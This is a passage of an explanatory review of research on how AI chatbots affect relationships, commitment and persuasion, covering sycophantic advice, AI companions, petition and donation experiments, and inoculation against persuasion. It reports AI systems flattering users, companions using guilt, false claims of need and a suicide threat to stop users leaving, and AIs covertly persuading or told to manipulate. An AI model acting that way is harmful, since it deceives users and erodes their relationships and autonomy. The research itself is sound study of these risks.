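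Supportive replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This could explain the results, since people who think mainly about themselves are less likely to make amends. Participants also rated the supportive AI as better and more trustworthy, and said they were more likely to use it again.

These results fit the idea that AI can affect a relationship without attacking it. Apologies help keep a relationship going, so an AI that makes people less willing to apologize could gradually damage it. But Cheng and colleagues measured intentions right after a single conversation, and they chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting people. They also didn't know who had been in the right in the real conflicts. Some participants may have owed nobody an apology, in which case the critical AI gave the bad advice.

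### Three weeks with an affirming AI

People who confide in a chatbot often do so repeatedly, so a single conversation may not show the full effect. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week trial. The researchers compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing.

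In the first study, people said they wanted emotional support and reassurance from those close to them much more than from AI. In the second, people who discussed a personal problem with the sycophantic AI felt they got more of both than people who talked to the neutral one. The sycophantic AI was no better at giving practical advice or new perspectives.

In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally talk to about their problem. After a conversation with the sycophantic AI, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 SD), and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD). Among people who named a friend or relative instead of a romantic partner, the effects were 0.21 and 0.29 SD.

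Romantic relationships might be better protected, but the evidence for this is weak. If a third of participants had named a partner, these figures would imply effects of about 0.12 and 0.20 SD for partners. With so few people in that group, the difference could easily be due to chance. How close people felt to the person they named made no reliable difference, although under the investment model closer ties should be harder to weaken.

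The trial randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group (a difference of 0.20 SD), but they spent just as much time with other people.

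Ibrahim and colleagues think the sycophantic AI raised the standard by which people judged their friends and family. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by their AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. This gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in social satisfaction. People's sense of being understood by others did not reliably change. In the investment model's terms, rewards stayed about the same while expectations rose.

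The statistics don't prove this explanation, because people who are unhappy with their social lives may give a friendly AI more credit. The lower satisfaction is also relative to the neutral AI, and people who used no AI completed only the first and last surveys, so the published comparison can't show whether the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The sycophantic AI's advice was more focused on the user and less considerate of others, and people said they were more likely to act on it. If they did, it might have affected their relationships in ways the trial didn't measure.

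### Whether affirmation makes people blame others

In an additional study with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that a sycophantic AI turns people against those they are in conflict with, which would be one simple explanation for the lower satisfaction. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than people who had talked to the neutral one, and were no less willing to consider the other person's perspective.

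This seems to contradict the finding that sycophantic AI makes people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement more likely comes from the studies' designs than from rival views. The most important difference is what the sycophantic AI was compared with. In the live conversations of the earlier experiments, the researchers told the other AI to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap of 1.04 points therefore combines any effect of support with any effect of criticism. The same gap could appear if criticism made people doubt themselves and support had no effect.

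Results from the three-week trial fit this explanation. People who used the sycophantic AI felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging AI, but not reliably more certain than people who used the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues also report that people often took neutral replies as approval. Someone who describes a quarrel and hears no objection may assume they did nothing wrong.

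The papers also measured different things. Sycophancy could make people feel more justified without making them blame anyone else. For example, a woman who missed her brother's birthday might decide that this was reasonable without blaming him for being upset. To test this, researchers could randomly assign people to a supportive, neutral or critical AI, or to no conversation, and then ask them all about their own behaviour, the other person's behaviour and their willingness to apologize.

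The comparison with a critical AI is more useful if people without a sycophantic AI would have asked a friend who told them they were wrong. If they would have used a more balanced chatbot instead, the comparison with a neutral AI is more useful, and it shows no sign that sycophancy makes people blame others more.

### One side of the story

A chatbot usually gets only one person's account of a relationship. Someone might write that their partner has been distant lately. If the chatbot offers tips for coping with a distant partner without asking whether the partner is ill or busy at work, the advice may be kind and sensible but still confirm a mistaken view.

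In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how the wording of such messages affects the replies. They wrote 300 messages based on relationship problems that people discuss on social media, then made eight versions of each. The versions were phrased as statements, questions or commands, and half assumed the user was right. The researchers sent all 2,400 to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, then followed each reply with a question such as "Are you sure?"

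Phrasing the message as a statement, a question or a command made no consistent difference. Messages that assumed the user was right had more influence, especially on the second reply. Both models became more likely to accept the user's account and moral position in the second reply, though Gemini's moral judgements shifted much less. This suggests that a chatbot might become less critical the longer someone discusses their partner with it, but two short replies are a poor guide to a long conversation. The automated scoring often disagreed with human ratings of whether a reply had accepted the user's account, so that result is less reliable.

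The study didn't include real users, so it can't show whether the replies would change how anyone saw their partner. Researchers could test this by asking each member of a couple to describe the same disagreement to a separate chatbot. If each chatbot accepts the account it is given, the partners' views of the disagreement should end up differing more than those of couples who give both accounts to a single chatbot.

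### A chatbot designed to help couples

Chatbots can also be designed to improve relationships. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 258 people with a relationship problem to talk to Amanda, a chatbot instructed to act as a relationship therapist, or to complete a writing task. The writing task was to think about a recent disagreement from the viewpoint of a neutral person who wanted the best for everyone.

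Over the next two weeks, both groups improved on 13 of 14 measures, including relationship satisfaction, communication and distress about the problem, and by similar amounts on almost all of them. Right after the session, people who had talked to Amanda were less likely to report withdrawing when their partner raised a problem, but this difference had disappeared two weeks later. With so many measures, one such difference could be due to chance.

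The trial does not show that Amanda helped, because every participant received one of the two treatments. People joined the study because they had a problem, and many problems get better within two weeks anyway. Regression to the mean would also produce some improvement. The analysis also left out people who didn't finish. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* (2025) reports that the researchers acknowledge this could exaggerate the benefits.

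The only measure that didn't improve was the one closest to commitment, which covered whether people felt able to handle future conflicts and felt good about the relationship's prospects. Its average started at about 5.9 out of 7, so there was little room for improvement. The investment model would also predict a stable score, since half an hour of conversation hardly changes what people have invested or what alternatives they have.

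Amanda was instructed to validate people's feelings, and it asked questions for most of the conversation and saved its advice for the end. Validating feelings isn't necessarily sycophantic, since a therapist can accept that someone feels hurt without agreeing that they were right to read their partner's messages. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by comparing a chatbot that validates people's feelings with one that also endorses what they did.

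### AI companions that discourage people from leaving

Some people form romantic relationships with AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun such a relationship between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared parts of their conversations. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, claimed to need their care and pushed for a more intense relationship. When one user suggested breaking up, the companion threatened suicide.

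Threats and false claims of need are manipulative because they use guilt and deception and give people no good reason to stay. Chen and Hiniker call these designs "Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns" and argue that they serve the company at the user's expense. Companies profit when people stay, so they have an incentive to make leaving hard.

The investment model helps explain why such tactics might work. Constant affection makes the relationship satisfying. The hours people spend talking and the private things they reveal are an investment they would lose if they deleted the companion, and caring for something that seems to need them adds to that investment. If people also see less of their friends, their alternatives get worse. A casual experiment could become a commitment that is hard to give up, even for someone who knows the companion is software.

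An AI companion could also weaken commitment to a human partner. It is always available and rarely asks for anything difficult, so it may seem like a good alternative. It could also raise expectations, as the sycophantic AI in the three-week trial may have done. Committed people tend to find fault with human rivals to their partner, but they may not do this with a chatbot because they may not see it as a rival.

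Interviews with 16 people can't show how common these tactics are or whether they keep anyone from leaving. The researchers recruited through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their experiences, so the participants may have had unusually intense relationships. A company could test whether the tactics keep people from leaving by randomly varying how its companion responds to goodbyes and recording how many people come back.

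### Whether AI makes people stay or leave

The studies described here measured willingness to apologize, satisfaction with social contact, expectations of a conversation, and confidence in a relationship, but not whether AI led anyone to stay with a partner or separate. None tested direct advice to leave a partner, so the prediction that committed people will resist such advice is untested.

The investment model allows a rough guess at the size of the effect. In the combined studies, a one-SD difference in satisfaction went with a 0.51 SD difference in commitment. If a sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction with a partner by 0.20 SD, as it did satisfaction with social contact in general, commitment would fall by about 0.10 SD. Multiplying by the correlation of 0.47 between commitment and staying gives a drop of about 0.05 SD in staying. If 20% of couples would have separated anyway, the separation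 rate would rise to about 22%.

This guess treats correlations as causes, and satisfaction with a partner may be harder to lower than satisfaction with social contact in general. The true effect could be zero or grow over years of use. Even an increase of 2 points would affect many couples if millions of people used such an AI. Detecting an increase of that size would take an experiment with about 6,500 people in each group, nearly five times as many as in the whole three-week trial.

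An experiment of that size could randomly assign people in relationships to use a sycophantic or a more balanced chatbot for personal advice, and follow them for a year. Researchers could ask repeatedly about expectations, alternatives, investments and commitment to see which changed first. They would have to exclude people at risk of violence, or at least not count every separation as a harm. For friends and relatives, they could record how often people got in touch and whether they made up after a quarrel.

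## Promises, public stands and actions

Many psychologists think that promises, such as public wedding vows, and other acts hold people to a position even when their feelings change. If they are right, a chatbot should struggle to reverse a position that someone has acted on. But it should also be able to create new commitments by getting people to act in small steps.

### Why acts bind people

In *The psychology of commitment*, Kiesler (1971) argued that an act binds people more tightly when it is public, important, repeated, freely chosen and hard to undo. Suppose someone signs an open letter against a new road. They can't deny having signed, so the easiest way to stay consistent is to keep opposing the road. If their employer had made them sign, they could tell themselves that the signature meant nothing. A large payment provides a similar excuse, which would explain why people were easier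 to persuade when Kiesler and Sakumura had paid them more.

An attack on their position can make committed people more willing to act for it. In one field study in Kiesler's book, women signed a petition about birth control information. Those who then received a leaflet attacking their position were more willing to volunteer for the cause than signers who received no leaflet.

Later research mostly supports Kiesler's account of which acts bind people. According to Isenberg and Brauer, public commitments work better than private ones because other people can hold you to them, and active commitments work better than passive ones. People who sign even a short oath of honesty at the start of a survey give more accurate answers.

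A prior commitment can also keep someone's behaviour the same when their beliefs change. *Behavior Change Mediated by Change in Belief* (Greenwald, 1964) found that a message changed beliefs without changing behaviour only among people who had committed themselves beforehand. A chatbot might therefore convince someone that a promise was foolish without getting them to break it.

### Small requests that lead to larger ones

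In 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser showed that agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a large one. They phoned Californian housewives and asked a few questions about household soap. A few days later, they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours listing everything in the women's cupboards. Of the women first asked about soap, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of those who received only the large request.

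In a second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only 17% of people agreed without an earlier request, compared with 76% of those whom the researchers had asked two weeks earlier to display a small sign about safe driving. Almost half still agreed when the earlier request was to sign a petition about keeping California beautiful.

Salespeople call this the foot-in-the-door technique. The most popular explanation is that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour. Someone who signs a petition may conclude that they are the sort of person who supports good causes, which would explain why signing a petition about litter made people more willing to display a sign about driving.

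The technique can be honest, since each request may be exactly what it seems. The related low-ball technique is deceptive, because the persuader makes a request look less demanding than it is and reveals the full terms only after people have agreed.

A small act can also make an argument more effective. Joule, Girandola and Bernard (2007), in *How can people be induced to willingly change their behavior?*, call this combination of argument and action "binding communication". A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could argue for a cause, suggest a small first step, and remind the user a week later of what they had said and done.

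### Getting people to sign and give

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Some participants spent about seven minutes talking to an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition on a subject such as child poverty, facial recognition or the welfare of pigs. The researchers told the AI not to reveal this goal. Control groups talked to an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling.

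To sign, people had to enter their full name and email address on the petition's website and agree to receive updates from the organization behind it. They could stop at any point. The table shows the increase in how often or how much people acted after the persuasive conversation.

| Action | First experiment (September 2025) | Second experiment (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | 12.8 pp | 19.7 pp |
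| Share of their own bonus donated to the organization | 4.9 pp | Not measured |
| Keeping money they had raised with the organization instead of moving it to another charity | 11.3 pp | Not measured |
| Giving the organization 25p that the researchers provided | Not measured | 6.1 pp |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised 3p per click (maximum 100) | 2.3 clicks | Not measured |

All of these effects were statistically significant, but the effect on clicking was no longer significant when the child poverty petition was excluded.

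The control groups heard no case for the petition before being asked to sign, so the effects include whatever a leaflet or a short speech would have achieved. The researchers compared their results with earlier experiments on petitions, some of which used face-to-face canvassing, and found that AI's effects were similar or larger. Those experiments varied a lot, so the comparison is approximate.

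### Eight ways of asking

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies:

- arousing empathy and moral outrage
- helping people plan when, where and how they would sign
- describing them as someone who acts on their values
- leading them through increasingly specific commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge
- asking them to imagine regretting that they had done nothing
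- giving facts about the issue
- giving facts about what one person's action can achieve
- using any combination of these

The combination raised signing most, by 23.7 percentage points (pp), followed by planning (21.2 pp) and the series of commitments (20.6 pp). Facts about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 pp, and the other four strategies averaged about 19 pp. With about 1,000 people per strategy, a gap of less than about 4 pp between two strategies could easily be due to chance.

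Of the eight strategies, the series of commitments is the closest to the foot-in-the-door technique, and it did only about one point better than the average strategy. But the experiment was not a fair test of the technique, because the steps were only words and came within minutes of each other from the same AI. Isenberg and Brauer report that the technique generally works better after a delay and when someone else makes the larger request. A better test would have one AI ask for a small act one week and a different AI ask for a larger one the next.

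### Changing minds and changing behaviour

In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, the correlation was 0.18 across the eight strategies.

These correlations are very uncertain because they rest on few conditions. A rough calculation gives 95% intervals of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second, so a fairly strong link is still possible. The eight strategies also had similar effects on signing, which left little variation to explain. And the correlations compare types of conversation rather than people, so an individual whose support increased may well have become more likely to sign.

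The results for information are more convincing. In the first experiment, telling the AI to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but the effects on signing were about the same (12 and 13 pp). In both experiments, when people said they learned more from a conversation, it had a larger effect on their attitudes but not on signing. Information seems to be what makes AI persuasive about policy, so findings about changing opinions may be a poor guide to changing behaviour.

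One likely reason is that attitudes changed mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, while behaviour changed mainly among people who did. A supporter may agree completely with a petition but never have got round to signing it, and an opponent may become less hostile but still not want to sign. The researchers found that limited room on the attitude scale did not explain the pattern.

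The increase in signatures is therefore mostly evidence that AI can get people to act on views they already hold, and is not evidence that AI can overcome a commitment. It may even show that commitment to a cause makes people easier to influence when the persuader is on the same side.

The experiments also didn't test whether signing protects people from later persuasion. Researchers could invite a random half of participants to sign a petition, then have an AI argue against it with everyone. They would need to compare everyone they invited with everyone they didn't, because people who choose to sign already support the petition more. If Kiesler was right, the AI should have less effect on the invited group, especially if the signatures are public.

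### AI against professional fundraisers

In the last of their 2026 studies, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The firm had worked for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023 and raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors. The canvassers earned £140 an hour. The AI, Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve.

Each of 2,888 people had a text conversation with a canvasser or the AI, or a neutral conversation, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus (interval 1.5 to 11.6) and the AI by 21.3 points (interval 16.6 to 26.0). The AI raised donations by 14.7 points more than the canvassers did (interval 11.3 to 18.1), or about 15p per person. It persuaded more people to give something,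 and those who gave also gave more.

The contest took place in a text chat, which gave the AI an advantage. Many fundraisers rely on their voice, their face and the awkwardness of walking away from someone, and they could use none of these. The AI also had a strategy that earlier experiments had shown to work. The result is good evidence that AI can raise more money than professionals in writing, but it is weak evidence about conversations on a doorstep.

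About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this new decision, and the gap between them was 1.4 pp (interval −2.2 to 5.0). If the first donation had led people to see themselves as supporters of the charity, those who had talked to the AI should have kept giving more. The study could have missed a small lasting effect, partly because the original control group had only 341 people, but there is no sign that one successful request created a lasting commitment.

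### Whether giving away pennies tells us much

One objection is that people will readily do things that cost them only a few pence. The £1 was a bonus participants had only just received, and signing a petition takes a minute. By contrast, the charity's real donors gave the firm an average of about £36 each. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves describe the donation as low-stakes.

The first political-action experiment provides a little evidence about larger amounts, because participants were randomly given a bonus of 50p, £1, £2 or £4. The AI raised donations by 8p on average and by 12p among people with the two larger bonuses, which implies an increase of about 4p among those with the two smaller ones. The AI's effect in pence was therefore about three times as large when the average bonus was four times as large. That suggests the effect doesn't vanish as soon as the stakes rise, but £4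 is too little to show what would happen with £400. The clicking task, which demanded the most effort, gave the weakest result.

Small acts can still matter. A campaign may need only signatures, and a petition also gives an organization email addresses it can use to ask for more. The foot-in-the-door research suggests that some people will then agree, although the follow-up on donations is a reason for doubt. The objection applies most strongly to using these results as evidence that a chatbot could persuade people to give up their savings or their job.

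### Investments and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues studied financial, health and policy choices among 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. In the financial part, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small real bonus, £1 in Britain, on that division. In the health part, they chose between a stronger and a gentler supplement for a problem such as poor sleep, and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. In the policy part, they could donate some of the bonus to a campaign group. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and campaign groups, which participants learned only afterwards.

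The percentages in the table come from the published counts. Figures for changing sides include only people who initially disagreed with the position the AI or the cards supported.

| Outcome | One-sided information cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to use manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed preferred fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
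| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

AI influenced financial choices the most, and finance was the only area where it reliably changed what people did with their money. On policy, about 40% of people who talked to either AI agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those given the cards, but the increase in donations could be due to chance. King (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, notes that success in one area did not predict success in another.

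People who invested their bonus may have been acting in their own interests. The researchers told them the stake could double, stay the same or halve. If these outcomes were equally likely, £1 would return about £1.17 on average. Talking through an unfamiliar decision may simply have made people more confident about investing.

The weak results for health don't show that people guard their health choices more carefully. The cards were more persuasive for health than in other areas, perhaps because they looked like user reviews, so the AI had less to add. Participants also found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive about health, which the researchers think may be a side effect of its safety training. None of the participants had used these supplements or owned these funds before, so the study tested preferences formed a few minutes earlier rather than long-standing commitments, such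 as taking the same tablets for ten years on a doctor's advice.

Telling the AI to manipulate people clearly affected whether they changed sides only in the health part. In the policy conversations, the AI told to manipulate used a manipulative tactic in 30% of its replies, compared with 9% for the AI given only a hidden goal, but it was not reliably more successful. People changed their minds less when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the media. The appeals to fear and guilt didn't necessarily cause the resistance, because the AI may have turned to them when people were already resisting.

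In the policy and health parts, Indian participants were less likely than British and American ones to become firmer in their initial view, but more likely to agree to an action or give up money. These comparisons include people who only read the cards, so they reflect differences between the participants more than any effect of AI.

### Breaking a promise or a professional duty

The acts in these experiments, such as signing a petition or giving away part of a bonus, were all new and small, and nobody had to go back on their word to do them. None of these studies tested whether AI can persuade people to break a promise or neglect a professional duty, and their results are a poor guide to whether it can.

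A promise gives someone else a reason to complain if you break it. Professional duties usually have further protection. A nurse could lose their job for telling a stranger about a patient's illness, and can answer even the cleverest argument by saying that the rules don't allow it. Many professional duties also have the features that Kiesler thought made acts binding, since people take them on publicly and by choice, and act on them every day.

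A persuader may be able to get someone to break a duty without arguing against it. A chatbot posing as a doctor in an emergency could convince a nurse that duty requires sharing a patient's information. It might first ask which ward the patient is on, then who is treating them, and only then what is wrong. A commitment to confidentiality offers little protection to someone who doesn't realize they are breaking it. Training in how to check a caller's identity would probably help more than a stronger sense of duty.

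Experiments on serious duties raise ethical problems, and King says that Google DeepMind is still exploring how to study manipulation ethically when the stakes are higher. Promises are easier to test. Researchers could ask some participants to promise a partner that they will finish a boring task that earns the partner money, and give others the same task without a promise. An AI would then try to talk half of each group into stopping early, while the rest had a neutral conversation. If promises protect people, the AI should have less effect on those who made one. Researchers could also vary whether the promise was public and whether people chose to make it, to test whether Kiesler's account also holds when the persuader is a machine.

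## Beliefs that have never been attacked, and inoculation

Some beliefs have never needed defending, because almost everyone shares them. Few people have heard an argument against brushing their teeth, for example, so few have had to think of a reply. In the early 1960s, the American psychologist William McGuire called such beliefs cultural truisms and found that a single hostile essay could badly weaken them.

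### Confident but undefended

McGuire compared a person who holds a truism to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who looks healthy but has no resistance to disease. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), he suggested that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding counterarguments, so they stay confident but never collect reasons for what they believe.

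In the updating formula, a truism is a view with an extreme rating and little weight. Suppose someone rates a truism at 95 out of 100 with a weight of p = 0.5, then receives a trusted message that supports a rating of 20 and has a weight of e = 1. Their rating drops to (47.5 + 20) / 1.5 = 45. If they had examined the question beforehand and had p = 9, their rating would drop only to 87.5.

Vinson (1978), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, describes how McGuire found truisms by testing students. More than 75% of them chose the top of a 15-point scale to show agreement with these health beliefs:

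- It is a good idea to brush your teeth after every meal.
- Mental illness is not contagious.
- Penicillin has almost always been of great benefit to mankind.
- Everyone should have a chest X-ray every year to catch tuberculosis early.

In 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis gave students short defences of these beliefs, supposedly as part of a test of analytical thinking. Supportive defences gave reasons for the belief, while refutational defences mentioned arguments against it and answered them. Two days later, the students read essays attacking the beliefs. The table shows the averages that Vinson reports.

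| Treatment | Average belief (15-point scale) |
|---|---|
| No defence and no attack | 12.62 |
| Attack only | 6.64 |
| Supportive defence, then attack | 7.39 |
| Refutational defence, then attack | about 10 |

The attack alone cut belief by about 6 points on the study's scale, equivalent to roughly 40 points on a 0 to 100 scale. The refutational defence prevented more than half of this fall, but the supportive defence was not reliably better than no defence. Yet when no attack followed, the supportive defence produced the strongest beliefs, averaging 14.34. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. Anyone who surveyed the students just before the attack would have wrongly expected those given the supportive defence to be the hardest to persuade.

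A fall of 40 points is far larger than the average shift of 9.4 points that AI achieved on British policy issues. But truisms start near the top of the scale, so they have much further to fall. The students also thought someone was testing their reasoning, so they may not have been on their guard.

### The steps of inoculation

McGuire thought people fail to defend truisms because they see no need to and have had no practice. Inoculation addresses both problems. His materials on the belief that everyone should see a doctor once a year show how it works:

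1. **Threat.** The message warns that people sometimes attack the belief. The reader realizes that it is open to question and has a reason to prepare.
2. **Weakened counterargument.** The message mentions an objection, such as that yearly check-ups would swamp the medical system, without making the full case for it.
3. **Refutation.** The message explains in detail why the objection is wrong.
4. **Practice.** The reader works through the answer and begins to think of others. In some versions of the 1961 experiment, students wrote the refutations themselves.

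A supportive defence leaves out the threat, so people have little reason to take in arguments for something they already think is obvious.

The basic result held in a much larger replication. Fransen, Mollen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Sixty Years Later* (2023) with 679 students at Dutch universities and two truisms, the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. Belief fell by 2.2 points out of 15 without a defence, 2.4 after a supportive essay and 1.4 after a refutational one, so inoculation prevented just over a third of the fall.

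Some of that advantage appeared before the attack, because inoculated students were already slightly less sure of the truisms. After the attack, they were only 0.6 points above the undefended students. The researchers also dropped students who scored below 10 after the first session. The defences could have affected who stayed in, which makes the random assignment less reliable. For antibiotics alone, inoculation did not reliably beat no defence.

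Truisms were hard to find. None of the original ones averaged at least 13 among the Dutch students in a pilot test, perhaps because people now hear more disagreement about health. But belief in investing in education fell from 13.9 to 10.8 in the undefended group, or about 22 points on a 0 to 100 scale, after students read one essay attacking the idea. A little of this drop could be regression to the mean, since only high scorers remained and all of them read the attack.

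### Arguments people have not seen in advance

Inoculation might work only against the arguments it refutes, just as a vaccine against one disease rarely protects against another. McGuire tested this with 168 students at the University of Illinois. Each refutational defence answered two arguments, and the attack used either those two or two new ones. The table shows average belief when the defence came just before the attack.

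| Defence | No attack | Attack with refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supportive | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refutation alone protected almost completely against the arguments it had answered, but not at all against new ones. Adding a supportive defence helped against new arguments, probably because the threat now gave students a reason to use the supporting material. Some averages rest on as few as 24 ratings, so the smaller differences mean little. For instance, refutation followed by an attack left students more convinced than refutation alone, which makes no sense.

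In an earlier experiment that Vinson describes, the attack came a week after the defence, and the results were different. Refuting one set of arguments prevented about 40% of the damage done by another set. McGuire thought this was because frightened believers need time to gather their own reasons. He expected protection against new arguments to grow for a while and then fade as people lost the motivation to prepare.

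The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Students who had read a refutation did not reliably produce more or better arguments for the truism. They did find the attack less credible, rating it about 45 out of 70 compared with 54 among students given no defense, even when it used arguments they had not seen. Perhaps people who have seen two objections refuted expect the third to be wrong too.

Inoculation on one topic can also protect attitudes on others. In *Examining the Blanket of Protection Conferred by Inoculation* (2016), inoculated people changed their attitudes less when attacked on two of the three topics the treatment hadn't covered, mainly because they argued back more.

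John Banas and Stephen Rains combined later studies in a 2010 meta-analysis. According to Fransen and colleagues, the average effect was about 0.4 standard deviations compared with no defence and 0.2 compared with a supportive one. The meta-analysis could not include any of McGuire's own experiments because he had published too few statistics. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) notes that the meta-analysis also found protection against arguments the treatment hadn't mentioned.

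Inoculation does not protect every kind of commitment. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested whether it could help people keep their New Year's resolutions. The messages made people feel that their resolution was under threat, but didn't improve their attitude toward it, their confidence or their intention to keep it. People usually break resolutions because they are tired or tempted, and refuting arguments does little to help with either.

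### Teaching people to recognize manipulation

Writing a separate defence for every belief is slow, so Sander van der Linden, Jon Roozenbeek and others have extended inoculation from particular arguments to techniques of manipulation. They use short videos and games to show people weakened examples of tricks such as scapegoating or a false choice between two options. In one field experiment, 90-second videos of this kind ran as YouTube advertisements and reached about 5.4 million users, according to *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*.

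Fransen and colleagues argue that technique training works through a different process from McGuire's treatment. His treatment strengthens a particular belief by getting people to think about its subject, while technique training helps them notice that a message is suspicious. Someone can notice a trick and still be influenced by the message. *When Truth Misleads* (2026) adds that people may dismiss the training if they distrust the institution behind it.

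The main dispute is over whether the training makes people better judges or only more suspicious. Suppose someone rates true headlines at 5 out of 7 for accuracy and false ones at 3. If training lowers these ratings to 4 and 2, the person believes the false headlines less but is no better at telling them from true ones, because the gap is still 2. Better judgement, or discernment, would mean a wider gap. A study that shows people only false headlines can't distinguish better discernment from greater suspicion.

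*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence for and against inoculation. A reanalysis of inoculation games found that they made people more sceptical but no better at telling true information from false (discernment). Training against emotional language improved discernment only when researchers also reminded people to think about accuracy.

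In their own experiment, 749 Americans received one of five briefings before rating true claims and false ones that GPT-4o had written. The fullest briefing described 13 groups of persuasion strategies common in misinformation and added that using such a strategy doesn't make a claim false. Compared with no briefing, it widened the gap between ratings of true and false claims by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale, which could be due to chance. The gap widened by 0.42 points (interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims people called unfamiliar, and hardly changed for familiar ones.

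People reported how familiar the claims were only after the briefing, so the briefing could have affected their answers. It did not make them cynical, since belief in true claims averaged 5.1 in every group.

*Meta-Analysis Of Solutions To Wide-Spread Misinformation* (Hammel, 2025) reports that any resistance gained from inoculation almost always declines about two weeks after treatment. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) links the decline to fading memories of the training, citing work by Rakoen Maertens and colleagues. Maertens and colleagues found in 2025 that the effects of text and video treatments could last for a month, while those of games tended to fade faster. Booster sessions to refresh people's memory prolonged the protection.

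### A persuader with new arguments

If McGuire was right, AI should be able to weaken truisms, which everyone accepts and no one has examined, much faster than beliefs that people have had to defend. Asking people how sure they are would not reveal this vulnerability, because people are very sure of truisms.

Defences that rely on known arguments should also work less well against AI. McGuire's refutational messages each answered two objections, whereas the AI in the 2026 British experiments made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. A chatbot can respond to someone's prepared answer with an objection they have never considered. Defences that don't depend on particular arguments, such as a general warning or an understanding of how language models work, should work better.

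Warning people of a persuasion attempt supplies the threat part of inoculation without the refutation. Wood and Quinn (2003) point out in *Forewarned and forearmed* that persuasion researchers usually avoid warning participants because they assume it would create resistance. AI experiments often omit the warning too, so their results may overstate how persuasive a chatbot would be to people who know it is trying to persuade them.

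### Warning people about AI persuasion

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning of a few sentences on 3,208 Americans. The warning was that language models can sound confident but be wrong, can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 then argued about housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage.

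The warning reduced attitude change by 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment (interval 0.7 to 2.9) and by 3.2 points in the second, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. Some people in the second experiment also learned which side the AI would take, and this more specific warning reduced attitude change by 3.5 points. Knowing the AI's side in advance may add little because it becomes obvious once the AI starts to argue.

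Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48% across both experiments (interval 37% to 59%), but the exact share is less certain than this interval suggests. The average reduction was 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people who had no warning. This comparison is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently. The 8.4 points also include some regression to the mean, because the AI nearly always argued against people's starting position. Warnings can't prevent that regression, so they may have blocked more than a quarter of the real persuasion.

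It is also unclear how much the warning changed what people thought of the arguments, because someone who has just read that an AI may manipulate them might feel foolish admitting that it did. The researchers asked for people's views straight after the conversation, so they don't know whether the protection would last until the next one.

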